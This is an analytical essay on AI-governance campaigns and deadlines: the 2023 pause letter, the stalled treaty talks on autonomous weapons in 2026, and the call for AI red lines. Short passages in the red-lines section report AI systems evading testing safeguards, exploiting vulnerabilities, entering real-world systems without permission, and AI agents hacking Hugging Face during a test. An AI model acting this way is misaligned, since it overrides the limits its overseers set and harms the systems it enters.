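Musk had given a similar account in June 2023, when he told a conference in Paris that he had not thought anyone would agree to the pause but had wanted to put his view on record. Pichai had guessed that March that the letter was probably meant as "a conversation starter". So at least one of the people it was aimed at did not take it entirely literally, which may have made it easier to ignore.

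In spring 2023 Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 early signatories of the letter, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, doubted that anybody who signed had really expected one. Some signed despite disagreeing with the text, including the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, who "disagreed with almost every line". A large majority did not share the letter's apocalyptic fears and worried more about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs or careless engineering.

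People signed the letter because they thought AI was moving too fast and wanted somebody to notice. Some hoped to give developers an excuse for caution. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter offered companies "some cover" and believed they had slowed down a little, although he admitted nobody could know. Others wanted to reach regulators. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, expected a thousand signatures to make no difference by themselves, but thought regulators could. Joe Kwon, a researcher, would have been content with public attention to the risks even if the moratorium failed.

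The study was coursework, and about three-quarters of the people contacted for it did not contribute. Those who did may have been unusually thoughtful, or unusually keen to explain away a signature. Some interviews took place after Altman had dismissed the letter, when it was easy for signatories to say they had never expected a pause. Still, they spoke months before the six-month period ended, which makes them more convincing than anyone who gave the same explanation in September.

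The signature count is therefore a poor measure of support for the dated demand. The institute could show that tens of thousands of people had signed a call for a six-month pause, but many of the signatories in this sample supported something vaguer, and their aims largely differed from the one the letter put first.

### Did the letter change policy?

Governments took many actions on AI over the following year, and the institute lists many of them in its anniversary statements. It mostly presents them as coming after the letter, without claiming outright that the letter caused them. The evidence for a connection varies widely by case.

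| Event | Date | Connection to the letter |
|---|---|---|
| UNESCO urges governments to apply its AI ethics principles | March 2023 | Direct: UNESCO used the letter in its appeal, according to the Future of Life Institute |
| Twelve members of the European Parliament call for a world summit on AI | April 2023 | Direct: they were responding to the letter |
| US Senate hearings on AI | From May 2023 | Partial: Marcus, a signatory, testified, and Tegmark credits the letter |
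| AI companies make voluntary safety commitments at the White House | July 2023 | Indirect: Axios credits the letter with making fears about AI respectable |
| President Biden's executive order on AI | October 2023 | Timing only |
| 28 countries sign the Bletchley Declaration at the British summit | November 2023 | Mostly timing, though the European legislators had asked for a summit in April |
| The European Parliament passes the EU AI Act | March 2024 | Weak: the European Commission had proposed the law in 2021 |

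The clearest link comes from the European legislators who were working on AI legislation at the time. In their own open letter, they agreed with the institute's core message that powerful AI needed serious political attention, but they distanced themselves from its more alarmist statements and did not endorse the pause. The signatories in the MIT study had hoped for roughly this response, in which officials ignored the literal request but took up the worry behind it.

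The letter's connection to the AI Act itself is much weaker. Parliament did strengthen the draft during the six months, as the institute says, and added duties for developers of large general-purpose models. But legislators had been arguing about such models before the letter appeared, and ChatGPT had given them a pressing reason to settle the matter. The letter may have helped the side that wanted stricter rules, but nobody has shown that the final law would have been different without it.

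One of the institute's examples, reported in its newsletter, was the annual address in September 2023 in which Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, referred to the risk of extinction. She was quoting a different document, the one-sentence statement on extinction risk that the Center for AI Safety had published in May. The pause letter may have made that statement easier to sign, but the statement didn't ask for a pause or set a date.

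Similar content is not strong evidence of the letter's influence either. Biden's order directed developers to share the results of safety tests with the government, which fits the letter's call for oversight of highly capable systems. But many people had already proposed similar measures, so it is hard to tell whose advice the government took. Gebru and colleagues noted that they had recommended some of the letter's ideas two years earlier, including ways of distinguishing real from synthetic media.

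Interest in AI was also already surging by March 2023. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) examined 5,846 news articles from the six months before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Coverage grew so much after the launch that almost any topic related to AI would have received more space, including in outlets that had previously paid AI little attention. The data cannot establish causes, but the timing means that the letter's organisers were speaking to journalists and politicians who were already interested, and some of the hearings and meetings of 2023 would surely have happened without the letter.

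Press studies offer some support for both the letter's admirers and its critics. *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch* (2025) lists the letter among the news events that encouraged hyped language about AI, as Bender and Narayanan had feared it would, but does not measure how much of the hype came from the letter. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of three newspapers, in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil, from June 2020 to September 2023. The study found more critical reporting than the usual complaints about hype suggest, but also a recurring assumption that the technology's advance was inevitable. A call to pause had to overcome that assumption, and Tegmark was still complaining in September about the "defeatism" of people who thought superintelligence was bound to come.

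The letter's most distinctive policy was its fallback, a government moratorium on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. A moratorium adopted in 2023 would have been hard to explain without the letter, but none of the governments in the table adopted one. They took up safety testing, declarations of cooperation and rules for developers, all of which had other advocates and allowed the companies to keep training larger models.

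## What became of the 2026 date for a treaty on autonomous weapons?

In 2018, five years before the pause letter, campaigners were already asking for a treaty on military AI by a fixed date. They want rules for autonomous weapons, such as drones that select and attack targets on their own. Governments have not agreed on exactly how to define these weapons, according to Global Issues' *‘Politically unacceptable, morally repugnant’* (2025). In the same report, Guterres says that nobody should delegate life-or-death decisions to machines and calls for rules that hold people accountable.

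The main campaign group is Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that began work in April 2013 as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. By late 2018 it had 87 members in 49 countries. Human Rights Watch was a founding member, and one of its staff, Mary Wareham, coordinated the coalition in its early years. The ICRC, Pope Leo XIV and the Future of Life Institute have also called for limits on these weapons.

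### How one country can block a treaty

Most of the talks have taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which dates from 1980. The convention is a framework, and its rules on weapons are in five protocols, each about one kind of weapon, such as blinding lasers. A treaty on autonomous weapons would be the sixth protocol. The 128 parties decide by consensus, so in practice any one of them can block a proposal. They adopted their last protocol in 2003.

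The parties held their first meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2014 and later set up a group of government experts. The group can't negotiate a treaty without a mandate from the parties. A campaign that wants a treaty by a certain date therefore needs consensus twice, first on the mandate and then on the text. A government that opposes a treaty can block consensus at either stage, so it can take part in the talks for years without risking an outcome it dislikes.

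### The first date: the end of 2019

In August 2018, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Negotiate a Ban Treaty to Retain Human Control Over Force* (2018) asked the parties to adopt a mandate at their annual meeting on 23 November and to negotiate a new protocol by the end of 2019. "Negotiate" could mean holding talks or finishing them, but VOA reported that year that the coalition wanted states to conclude a treaty by the end of 2019.

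Thirteen months from mandate to treaty would have been about as fast as the landmine process. But the landmine negotiators had left the CCW, and this request kept the talks inside it. France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States had explicitly rejected negotiations in April, and the coalition noted in its press release that a single state could block them. The plan therefore required all five governments to stop objecting within three months. Peter Asaro, a campaigner quoted in the release, nevertheless described regulation as inevitable and said requests for more time sounded increasingly like excuses.

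The November meeting produced no mandate. Russia, acting alone, got the 2019 talks cut from ten days to seven. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, in *Fragile diplomatic talks on killer robots limp forward* (2018), blamed a decision-making process that lets a few states thwart the majority. It recalled that governments had gone outside the CCW to ban landmines and cluster munitions, and Wareham thought it "ever more likely" that they would again look for another route.

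By September 2019 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was asking foreign ministers to commit to launching negotiations "now" (*Only a new ban treaty will prevent a future of killer robots*, 2019). It had wanted governments to take this step ten months earlier. In November the parties gave the experts two more years, until a review conference at the end of 2021, to make recommendations on a "normative and operational framework". Russia and the United States argued that existing law was sufficient.

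Wareham and Kantack (2020) described that meeting for the coalition in *Report on Activities* but did not mention that the end-2019 date had passed. They reported that the number of countries calling for a ban had risen from 22 at the end of 2017 to 30 by October 2019. China, one of the 30, wanted to ban only the use of these weapons, not their development or production.

### The second date: 2026

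Guterres set the current date in July 2023, when he recommended in a policy brief, *A New Agenda for Peace*, that states conclude a binding instrument by 2026. Human Rights Watch (2023) called this a "bold timeframe". According to CADE's *Digital technologies in UN Secretary-General’s Policy Brief*, the instrument would prohibit weapons that work without human control and cannot comply with the laws of war, and regulate all other autonomous weapons.

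The 2026 date was much less ambitious than the coalition's first date, since it gave governments about three years. That was also the year of the CCW's next review conference and the last year of Guterres's term. But a UN Secretary-General has no vote in the CCW, so the new date left the CCW's consensus rule in place.

On 5 October 2023 Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, repeated the date in a joint appeal, asking leaders to launch negotiations and "to conclude such negotiations by 2026", as quoted in Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The request became weaker over the next three years.

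| When | Who | Request |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Guterres, in the policy brief | Conclude a binding instrument by 2026 |
| October 2023 | Guterres and Spoljaric | Launch negotiations and conclude them by 2026 |
| 2024 | Guterres, in a report for the General Assembly | Conclude a binding instrument by 2026 |
| May 2025 | Guterres, to a UN meeting in New York | Conclude a binding instrument by 2026 |
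| September 2025 | Guterres, to the Security Council | Conclude a binding instrument "by next year" |
| June 2026 | ICRC | Use the November review conference to launch negotiations |
| November 2026 | Guterres, to the review conference | "Move towards negotiating" a binding instrument |

The September 2025 wording comes from Mishra, in *AI must not decide humanity’s fate, UN chief warns Security Council*. Only 15 months remained, and governments still had no mandate to negotiate. By June 2026, the ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* was presenting the review conference as a chance to start talks. This was sensible, because even the fastest plan governments proposed that autumn allowed most of a year to negotiate a draft.

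When the conference ended, the Associated Press reported that Guterres had set a 2026 deadline for *launching* negotiations (ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026)). The original texts don't support this. The policy brief asks for a concluded instrument, and the joint appeal asks governments to finish negotiations as well as start them. The same news report says Guterres hoped for a binding deal "this year", which fits the original request better. The UN disarmament office may have contributed to the confusion, since its heading for the joint appeal (UNODA's *United Nations Secretary-General and the President of the International Committee* (2023)) mentions only launching negotiations, "as soon as possible".

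The difference affects how badly governments missed the date. If the deadline was for launching talks, they came within a few words of meeting it, but if it was for concluding a treaty, they had not begun negotiating it.

### The proposals before the conference

In October 2026 Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations on a protocol. Experts would meet for 25 days in 2027 and deliver a draft to that year's annual meeting, according to Løvold (2026), *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*. Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, which advocates for international law and favours a treaty, but the newsletter has followed the talks in unusual detail.

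Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee at the conference, then suggested a slower timetable of 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028. Stop Killer Robots still insisted on a one-year timetable. It argued that a mandate for anything less than a protocol would be "a meaningless waste of resources that states should reject".

On 29 October the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" on these weapons. The vote was 163 in favour and 5 against, with 9 abstentions (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted no. Such resolutions don't bind the CCW, so Russia and the United States could still block a mandate in Geneva three weeks later.

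### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak. The delegates met informally for the rest of the week to get around the objection. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on reporting by NPR and Politico.

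Russia contended that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms to a treaty. Supporters of a protocol replied that the existing laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind, JURIST reports. Both countries also have a practical interest, since they are developing such weapons. The Pentagon had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command the month before.

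A clear majority initially supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes in detail what happened to the proposal. By Thursday evening all its operative parts were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed wording. On Friday somebody suggested a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone in the room seemed to understand. The suggestion later became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".

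At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text still included a request for experts to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both the word "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions was gone. Tariq Rauf, a former official at the International Atomic Energy Agency, gives the same account of the change in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026).

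In the final decision, the parties put off the question of whether the instrument that the experts are to draft by 2028 will be binding.

Russia's veto was decisive that night, but two EU diplomats told Politico that the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had also resisted binding rules. France wanted a mixture of binding and non-binding parts, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol. With Russia taking most of the blame, less determined opponents didn't have to show how far they would have gone to stop a treaty. The consensus rule explains why the majority could not get its mandate, but it is hard to infer from the vetoes how many governments would have joined a treaty.

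### Was the new mandate progress?

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, called the decision a "significant achievement", though she conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called it a "significant step forward". A diplomat who attended told AFP that a protocol "remains a possibility" and that the mandate is short (Geo News, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, 2026).

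Campaigners were much less satisfied. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, called the decision "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Max Tegmark, who had organised the pause letter, said states had "agreed it is sufficient to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year".

Nakamitsu has a point if the comparison is with 2019, when the experts had to produce recommendations about a framework. They now have to draft an instrument by a stated year. Tegmark's description is a little unfair for the same reason. But Fihn is right about the delay, which could last longer than two years because the parties will again need consensus to adopt whatever the experts write. In October, Stop Killer Robots had urged states to reject any mandate that did not have a protocol as its goal, but the states that wanted a treaty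 accepted such a mandate.

A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that these states softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. The bargaining problem with deadlines recurred here, and the deadline worked against the people who wanted it. Russia was content for the conference to fail, so the approaching end put little pressure on it, while the majority needed some result and made nearly all the concessions.

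### What did the date achieve?

The 2026 date helped get governments to prepare. Richard Lennane, a disarmament adviser at the ICRC, said in October that states were responding to the joint appeal by drafting mandates and trying to move quickly. The ICRC had issued the appeal with Guterres and had an interest in saying so, but the proposals were real and included a negotiating timetable, so opponents had to object to something specific. Even without Guterres's date, though, the conference would have taken place in 2026 and the parties would have had to decide what to do about the expert group.

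It is harder to show that the date won over more governments. By November 2026 Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one, and a wider count cited by Løvold found 130 in favour of a treaty. Both figures are far higher than the 30 of 2019, but those 30 wanted an outright ban, which is a stronger position. The counts also don't show how much of the increase came after July 2023.

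In November 2023, the First Committee approved the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, with 164 countries in favour, 5 against and 8 abstaining. The committee's 2026 vote was almost identical, although the 2023 resolution had asked for a report from Guterres and the 2026 resolution called for negotiations. Keeping such a large majority for a stronger text is an achievement, but the majority did not grow. Voting for "an instrument" commits a government to very little, which probably explains why 163 countries voted for the 2026 resolution and only about 100 backed binding rules in Geneva.

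### Will governments leave the CCW?

In the landmine negotiations in Oslo, two-thirds of the delegates could settle disputes. Under the same rule in Geneva, a majority like the one in the First Committee would easily have approved a mandate. Campaigners have known this since at least 2018, when Wareham promised to pursue a treaty "through any means possible". In his 2024 report, Guterres encouraged the General Assembly to take up the subject alongside the CCW, according to *Politically unacceptable, morally repugnant, and should be banned*. Countries held consultations in New York in May 2025, but the attempt to get a mandate in 2026 still went through the CCW.

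One reason for this caution is that a treaty without Russia and the United States would not bind two of the countries most likely to use autonomous weapons. The landmine campaigners accepted a similar gap, but governments that want to do the same would need a host country for the talks and a group of states willing to break with their allies. The CCW at least keeps the military powers in the talks, although they used their place there to remove the word "negotiate" in November.

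Some governments had warned that failure would damage the CCW. Pakistan told the conference that it faced a decision that "makes or breaks the credibility of this convention", and Belgium had said in October that confidence in the convention would fall significantly without a treaty mandate. After the conference, Løvold wrote that states serious about protecting people from these weapons would now have to go elsewhere. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" and renewed its call for binding rules. On 24 November, Spoljaric told the Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control (ICRC, 2026).

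None of these statements announces a separate treaty process. Rauf told Deen that the governments most committed to binding rules are increasingly prepared to leave the CCW if it remains blocked. He expects the choice to depend on whether the next two years of drafting produce anything meaningful and, if they don't, whether the majority has the political will to leave. The new mandate may delay that decision by giving hesitant governments a reason to wait for the experts' report in 2028. Guterres won't be in office to press them, because his term ends on 31 December. Two days after the conference, he had turned to a new target, the framework for AI risks that he wants within a year.

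## How far has the call for AI red lines by the end of 2026 got?

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urges governments to reach "an international agreement on red lines for AI" by the end of 2026 and to make sure that the red lines are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". The agreement it proposes would build on existing rules and companies' voluntary promises, and hold every provider of advanced AI to the same thresholds. It gives a ban on autonomous weapons as one of ten examples of red lines, so the weapons conference in November was a setback for this campaign too.

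The lead organisers are Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who heads CeSIA, and Niki Iliadis, who directs The Future Society's work on global AI governance. They invite only people and organisations "of significant standing or achievement" to sign, and they review each submission. This makes it harder to add false names, as pranksters did to the pause letter. By the summer of 2026, more than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations had backed the call. Fifteen signatories have won a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science.

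Senior people at AI companies signed this time, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton. Signatories in China include the computer scientist Andrew Yao, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the AI developer Z.ai. But a chief scientist's signature does not commit the company, and the best-known politicians on the list, such as Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia and Mary Robinson of Ireland, have left office and can't commit a government.

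### Which red lines?

The organisers probably collected more signatures by not endorsing any specific red line, because people worried mainly about surveillance and people worried mainly about losing control of AI could both support the call. This is less helpful to governments, because even those that agree with the whole call have no text to sign.

Governments have already accepted some of the ten examples in some form. The United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. All 193 members of UNESCO adopted a recommendation in 2021 that opposes using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. Other examples would need a lot of technical work first. Officials would have to agree on how to measure persuasion, for instance, before they could enforce a ban on manipulating large populations with systems whose powers of persuasion "demonstrably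 exceed human expert levels".

Governments cannot meet the demand by repeating old promises, because it requires enforcement. Nobody can penalise a state for ignoring UNESCO's recommendation, for example.

The organisers report that experts' views are converging. In six months they held six workshops in five countries, with officials from the EU, Brazil, India, Japan and elsewhere. They say the same six areas of concern came up independently each time: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive hacking, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because all six are among the campaign's own examples, and people at the workshops may have been responding to ideas the organisers had already put to them. Agreeing that AI-assisted hacking is dangerous is also much easier than agreeing on what a developer may not release.

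### Two standards for the same date

The organisers call for an enforceable agreement by the end of 2026, but the next steps they suggest for the same date are much smaller. States could begin work on a General Assembly resolution that welcomes the red lines and invites negotiations, or ministers from willing states could issue a joint statement launching negotiations on a binding treaty. The organisers write that the resolution could be "initiated", so the Assembly might not have to adopt it by December.

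Even if negotiations moved as fast as those on landmines, these two standards would be met about a year apart. The organisers want any "future treaty" to contain a list of prohibitions, verification that outsiders can audit, and an independent body to oversee it. The phrase "future treaty" suggests they did not expect a finished one in 2026. Perhaps they wrote the headline for the public and the next steps for diplomats, or hoped for a political agreement that governments could apply while they negotiated a treaty. In either case, if ministers launched negotiations in December, it would be reasonable for the organisers to call that a success and for their critics to say that governments had missed the date.

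### The planned steps, from Delhi to New York

The organisers wanted India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026 to build on a 2024 summit in Seoul, where leading AI companies had promised to set thresholds beyond which they would consider a severe risk intolerable. Each company chooses its own thresholds, and the organisers hoped that states would replace them with shared ones, which could then go into national regulation and public purchasing rules.

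The organisers held a workshop in Delhi during the summit. On 20 February AI Safety Connect, which later joined them in a new statement, ran a session there on the widening gap between the rapid deployment of AI and adequate safety measures, according to dig.watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). In their later account of the campaign's progress, the organisers mention their workshop but no endorsement of red lines by states, which they are very unlikely to have left out. In September CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect complained that companies still "set, measure, and judge their own limits". Governments did not turn the Seoul promises into common thresholds in Delhi, whatever else they agreed there.

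The campaign also hoped for help from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a new UN-backed body that could publish a brief on which red lines were technically clear and verifiable. On 21 September its members warned that current safeguards were "unravelling" after AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face during a test run by OpenAI, according to Aguirre's *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026). The warning strengthens the case for acting quickly, but it doesn't give diplomats a definition they could put in a treaty. The panel released a brief on 22 November, but it covers how countries can build their own AI capacity. It recommends that they test systems in their own languages, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), which carries a report by the UN's news service.

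In July states met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The organisers wanted an outcome document with a set of clear red lines. Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI. Their presence should make future rules more legitimate, but a meeting with so many newcomers was unlikely to settle technical definitions. In November he described the world's protections against AI risks as fragmented and told reporters that "we need a common foundation for AI safety", so governments had probably not agreed on one in Geneva.

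During the General Assembly's week of speeches in September, 135 national leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of the technology. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council and asked for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

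In October, the Assembly's members voted for negotiations on autonomous weapons, one of the red-lines campaign's ten examples. That was close to what the organisers had suggested for the end of the year. But the vote came out of a separate campaign that began several years before the red-lines call, and it did not sway the weapons conference.

### The leaders' call for control of frontier AI

The most prominent response by governments came on 21 September 2026, a day before the campaign's first anniversary, when Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published a joint appeal (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

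The leaders describe AI's benefits for people's lives, science and the economy, then warn that frontier models pose serious risks to safety and security if they are not properly managed. They cite recent cases in which AI systems got around testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and entered real-world systems without permission. They also cite warnings from scientists and executives that AI development could outpace our ability to manage it. They write that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" and that its development and use must comply with international law. They also want to avoid widening the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits.

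They make three requests, each to a different group:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before they deploy a model and enough access for qualified independent evaluators to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
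- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together "when capability thresholds are crossed".

Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries supported the appeal at its launch, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Two were from Finland, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. The other European countries were Norway, Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia, Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Moldova. The remaining countries were Australia, Canada, Singapore, Kazakhstan, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates.

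Support grew quickly. Stanciuc reported 21 supporting countries the next day, and on 24 September the red-lines organisers counted more than 27 heads of state and government among the supporters. The governments of the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based, were not among the original signatories. France, the United Kingdom and Japan were also missing at first. Trump rejected international control the day after the launch, which made it very unlikely that the United States would join.

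This falls well short of the campaign's main demand. The leaders prohibit nothing, set no date and leave enforcement to an institution they only propose to explore. The capability thresholds they mention come closest to red lines, but if a company crossed one, the only consequence would be a meeting of states.

It comes closer to the smaller step that the organisers suggested for the end of the year. They had imagined ministers from an alliance of willing states launching negotiations with a joint statement. This one was signed mostly by presidents and prime ministers, some of them from outside the usual group of rich Western countries. The leaders took up verification and an international body, two of the three things the organisers want in a treaty. But they did not launch negotiations, and exploring an institution commits a government to very little.

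The Future of Life Institute had similar reservations. Its chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, called the week's speeches inspiring but wanted "practical solutions". He asked every country to license AI companies, make them and their executives liable for serious harm, halt the most dangerous developments and bar companies that break basic safety rules from its market. A country could adopt most of these measures without an international agreement. Four days later, the institute's policy director responded to the leaders in *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), demanding immediate limits on recursive self-improvement.

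### What the organisers asked for a year later

The red-lines organisers had made the same demand on 24 September, in a statement with AI Safety Connect titled "As countries come together on AI, we urge limiting recursive self-improvement". CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect welcomed the leaders' appeal and urged more governments to join it. They asked for immediate negotiations on international thresholds and on an authority that could verify them. They mentioned the end-2026 date but did not repeat the request for an agreement by then.

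In September 2026, just over three months remained before the end of the year, about as long as the landmine negotiators needed for their final conference and the signing alone. Asking for negotiations was therefore the realistic choice, as the Red Cross's request for the weapons conference had been in June. But it also meant that the organisers were asking for a process to start when, by their headline request, it should have been nearly finished.

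They had also become more specific. Self-improvement had been only one of the examples in the red-lines call, and now they put it first. They argued that AI already advances faster than institutions can respond, and that systems able to improve themselves would dangerously widen the gap. They suggested the limits that companies already set for themselves as a starting point for a common threshold.

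The rest of their list is closer to ordinary regulation than to prohibitions. They want clear liability and an independent authority that would require developers to show that their most capable systems are safe, including those used only internally. They also want auditors, rather than companies, to decide what to test and to be free to publish the results. Under their proposals, companies would report and investigate serious incidents, and governments would prepare an international response that includes ways of shutting systems down.

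The appeal the leaders had just signed already covered testing, common standards and incident reports, so the organisers could ask for stronger versions of policies that more than 20 governments accepted in principle. Their requests gave officials something more definite to work on, but made little progress towards a list of prohibitions. Four days after publication, 22 organisations and nine individuals had signed the requests. Far more had signed the red-lines call, but that campaign had been collecting names for a year.

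### The Paris declaration

Governments and companies went further in some respects on 9 November, when Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting in Paris. The resulting declaration names the Finnish and Norwegian appeal as part of the groundwork. Counts of the signatories differ. Stanciuc listed six countries and ten companies, while Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies. The Dutch list adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and omits the Japanese company Sakana AI. Two weeks later Macron put the numbers at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign.

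The signatories agreed to set up a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They also agreed to publish their evaluation findings in a standard format, except for sensitive material, and to create a shared public repository. Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks. Policymakers promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

One of the campaign's ten example red lines is a ban on developing AI that nobody can immediately switch off if humans lose control of it. In Paris the developers made one promise that comes close to this, committing themselves to "fail-safe mechanisms" for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. But they promised to build such mechanisms, whereas a ban would make it illegal to build a system without one. The commitment also does not cover Google, Meta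 or other companies that stayed away.

The declaration also commits its signatories to "strict compliance" with safety standards, but national authorities establish or recognise those standards, so a country with weak standards would have little to enforce. Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, one of the two groups that run the red-lines campaign, thinks the text lacks teeth. That is probably fair, and it means the organisers are unlikely to present the Paris declaration as the agreement they wanted. Macron has since suggested a way to strengthen it, by making acceptance of its principles a condition of market access, which could matter much more than a signature to companies that want to sell in Europe.

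### Bridgetown and the one-year request

On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown. There, Guterres asked for a framework on AI risks within a year, most of which falls in his successor's term.

News reports differ on what the UN chief wants governments to do. Xinhua and AFP, the latter in The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), reported that he urged them to develop the framework within a year. The UN's own report, as carried by allAfrica, quotes him as asking states to "begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework" and gives no deadline. These accounts can both be right if he wants governments to start talking now and finish by November 2027. But people could easily become confused about this date, as they did about his date for autonomous weapons.

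The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation and oversight, and support for countries that lack the means to apply these measures. The list contains ways of managing risk but no prohibitions, so governments could give Guterres everything he asked for in 2027 and still have no red lines. But inspectors and common tests would help anyone who later wanted to enforce a ban, and some governments may find it easier to agree on tests first.

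The participants' *Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity* also urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, and proposed shared regional pools of computing power. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said small states often have no say in the rules that affect them. When an interviewer asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to an AI company's models in an emergency, she said yes, and that it should be a condition of the sale. A small country might manage to get such a clause into a contract without waiting for a treaty, if the company wanted its business enough.

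Mottley also said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. This sounds like the Finnish and Norwegian appeal, which Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said the summit had heeded, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. Her view is to be expected, since Finland helped start the appeal, but the two processes do seem to be drawing closer together.

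### What could still happen by 31 December?

None of the autumn's three main initiatives meets either of the campaign's standards.

| Initiative | Prohibitions | Verification or oversight | Treaty negotiations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' appeal, 21 September | None | Independent evaluation; states to explore an international institution | Not launched |
| Paris declaration, 9 November | None, though developers promise shutdown mechanisms | Independent evaluation under national authorities | Not launched |
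| Guterres's request in Bridgetown, 23 November | None | Independent evaluation and oversight | States to begin discussions on a framework |

As of 6 December, governments will almost certainly not meet the call's main request, because they would have to choose the red lines, agree on a text and set up enforcement in the 25 days that remain.

Governments already seem to be planning for later dates. Guterres's request runs to November 2027. The British government wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026).

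The organisers' smaller step is still possible. A few ministers could agree on a joint statement in days, and the countries behind the leaders' appeal are the obvious candidates. France holds the presidency of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, until 31 December and has named AI safety as a priority. To count as the smaller step, the ministers' statement would have to announce negotiations on a binding treaty about red lines. Another promise to explore the subject, or to test models more carefully, would not be enough.

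A General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations on AI red lines could also meet the call. If "initiated" means only that a government has submitted a draft, a single country could meet it, but few people outside the campaign would regard that as a success. The organisers also wanted the resolution to welcome red lines that states had already defined in Geneva. Without an agreed list, the resolution would have to name some or ask negotiators to identify them.

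A declaration in which governments named several prohibitions, without enforcement or a plan for a treaty, would be harder to judge. It would fail the headline request and, read strictly, the smaller step as well, yet it would give the campaign its first list of red lines that governments accept. The organisers could fairly count an enforceable agreement without the United States and China as an international agreement, since they cite the landmine treaty as proof that willing states can act without the largest military powers. But they also want every provider of advanced AI held to the same thresholds, and such a treaty would reach many of the leading developers only when they sell in countries that had joined.

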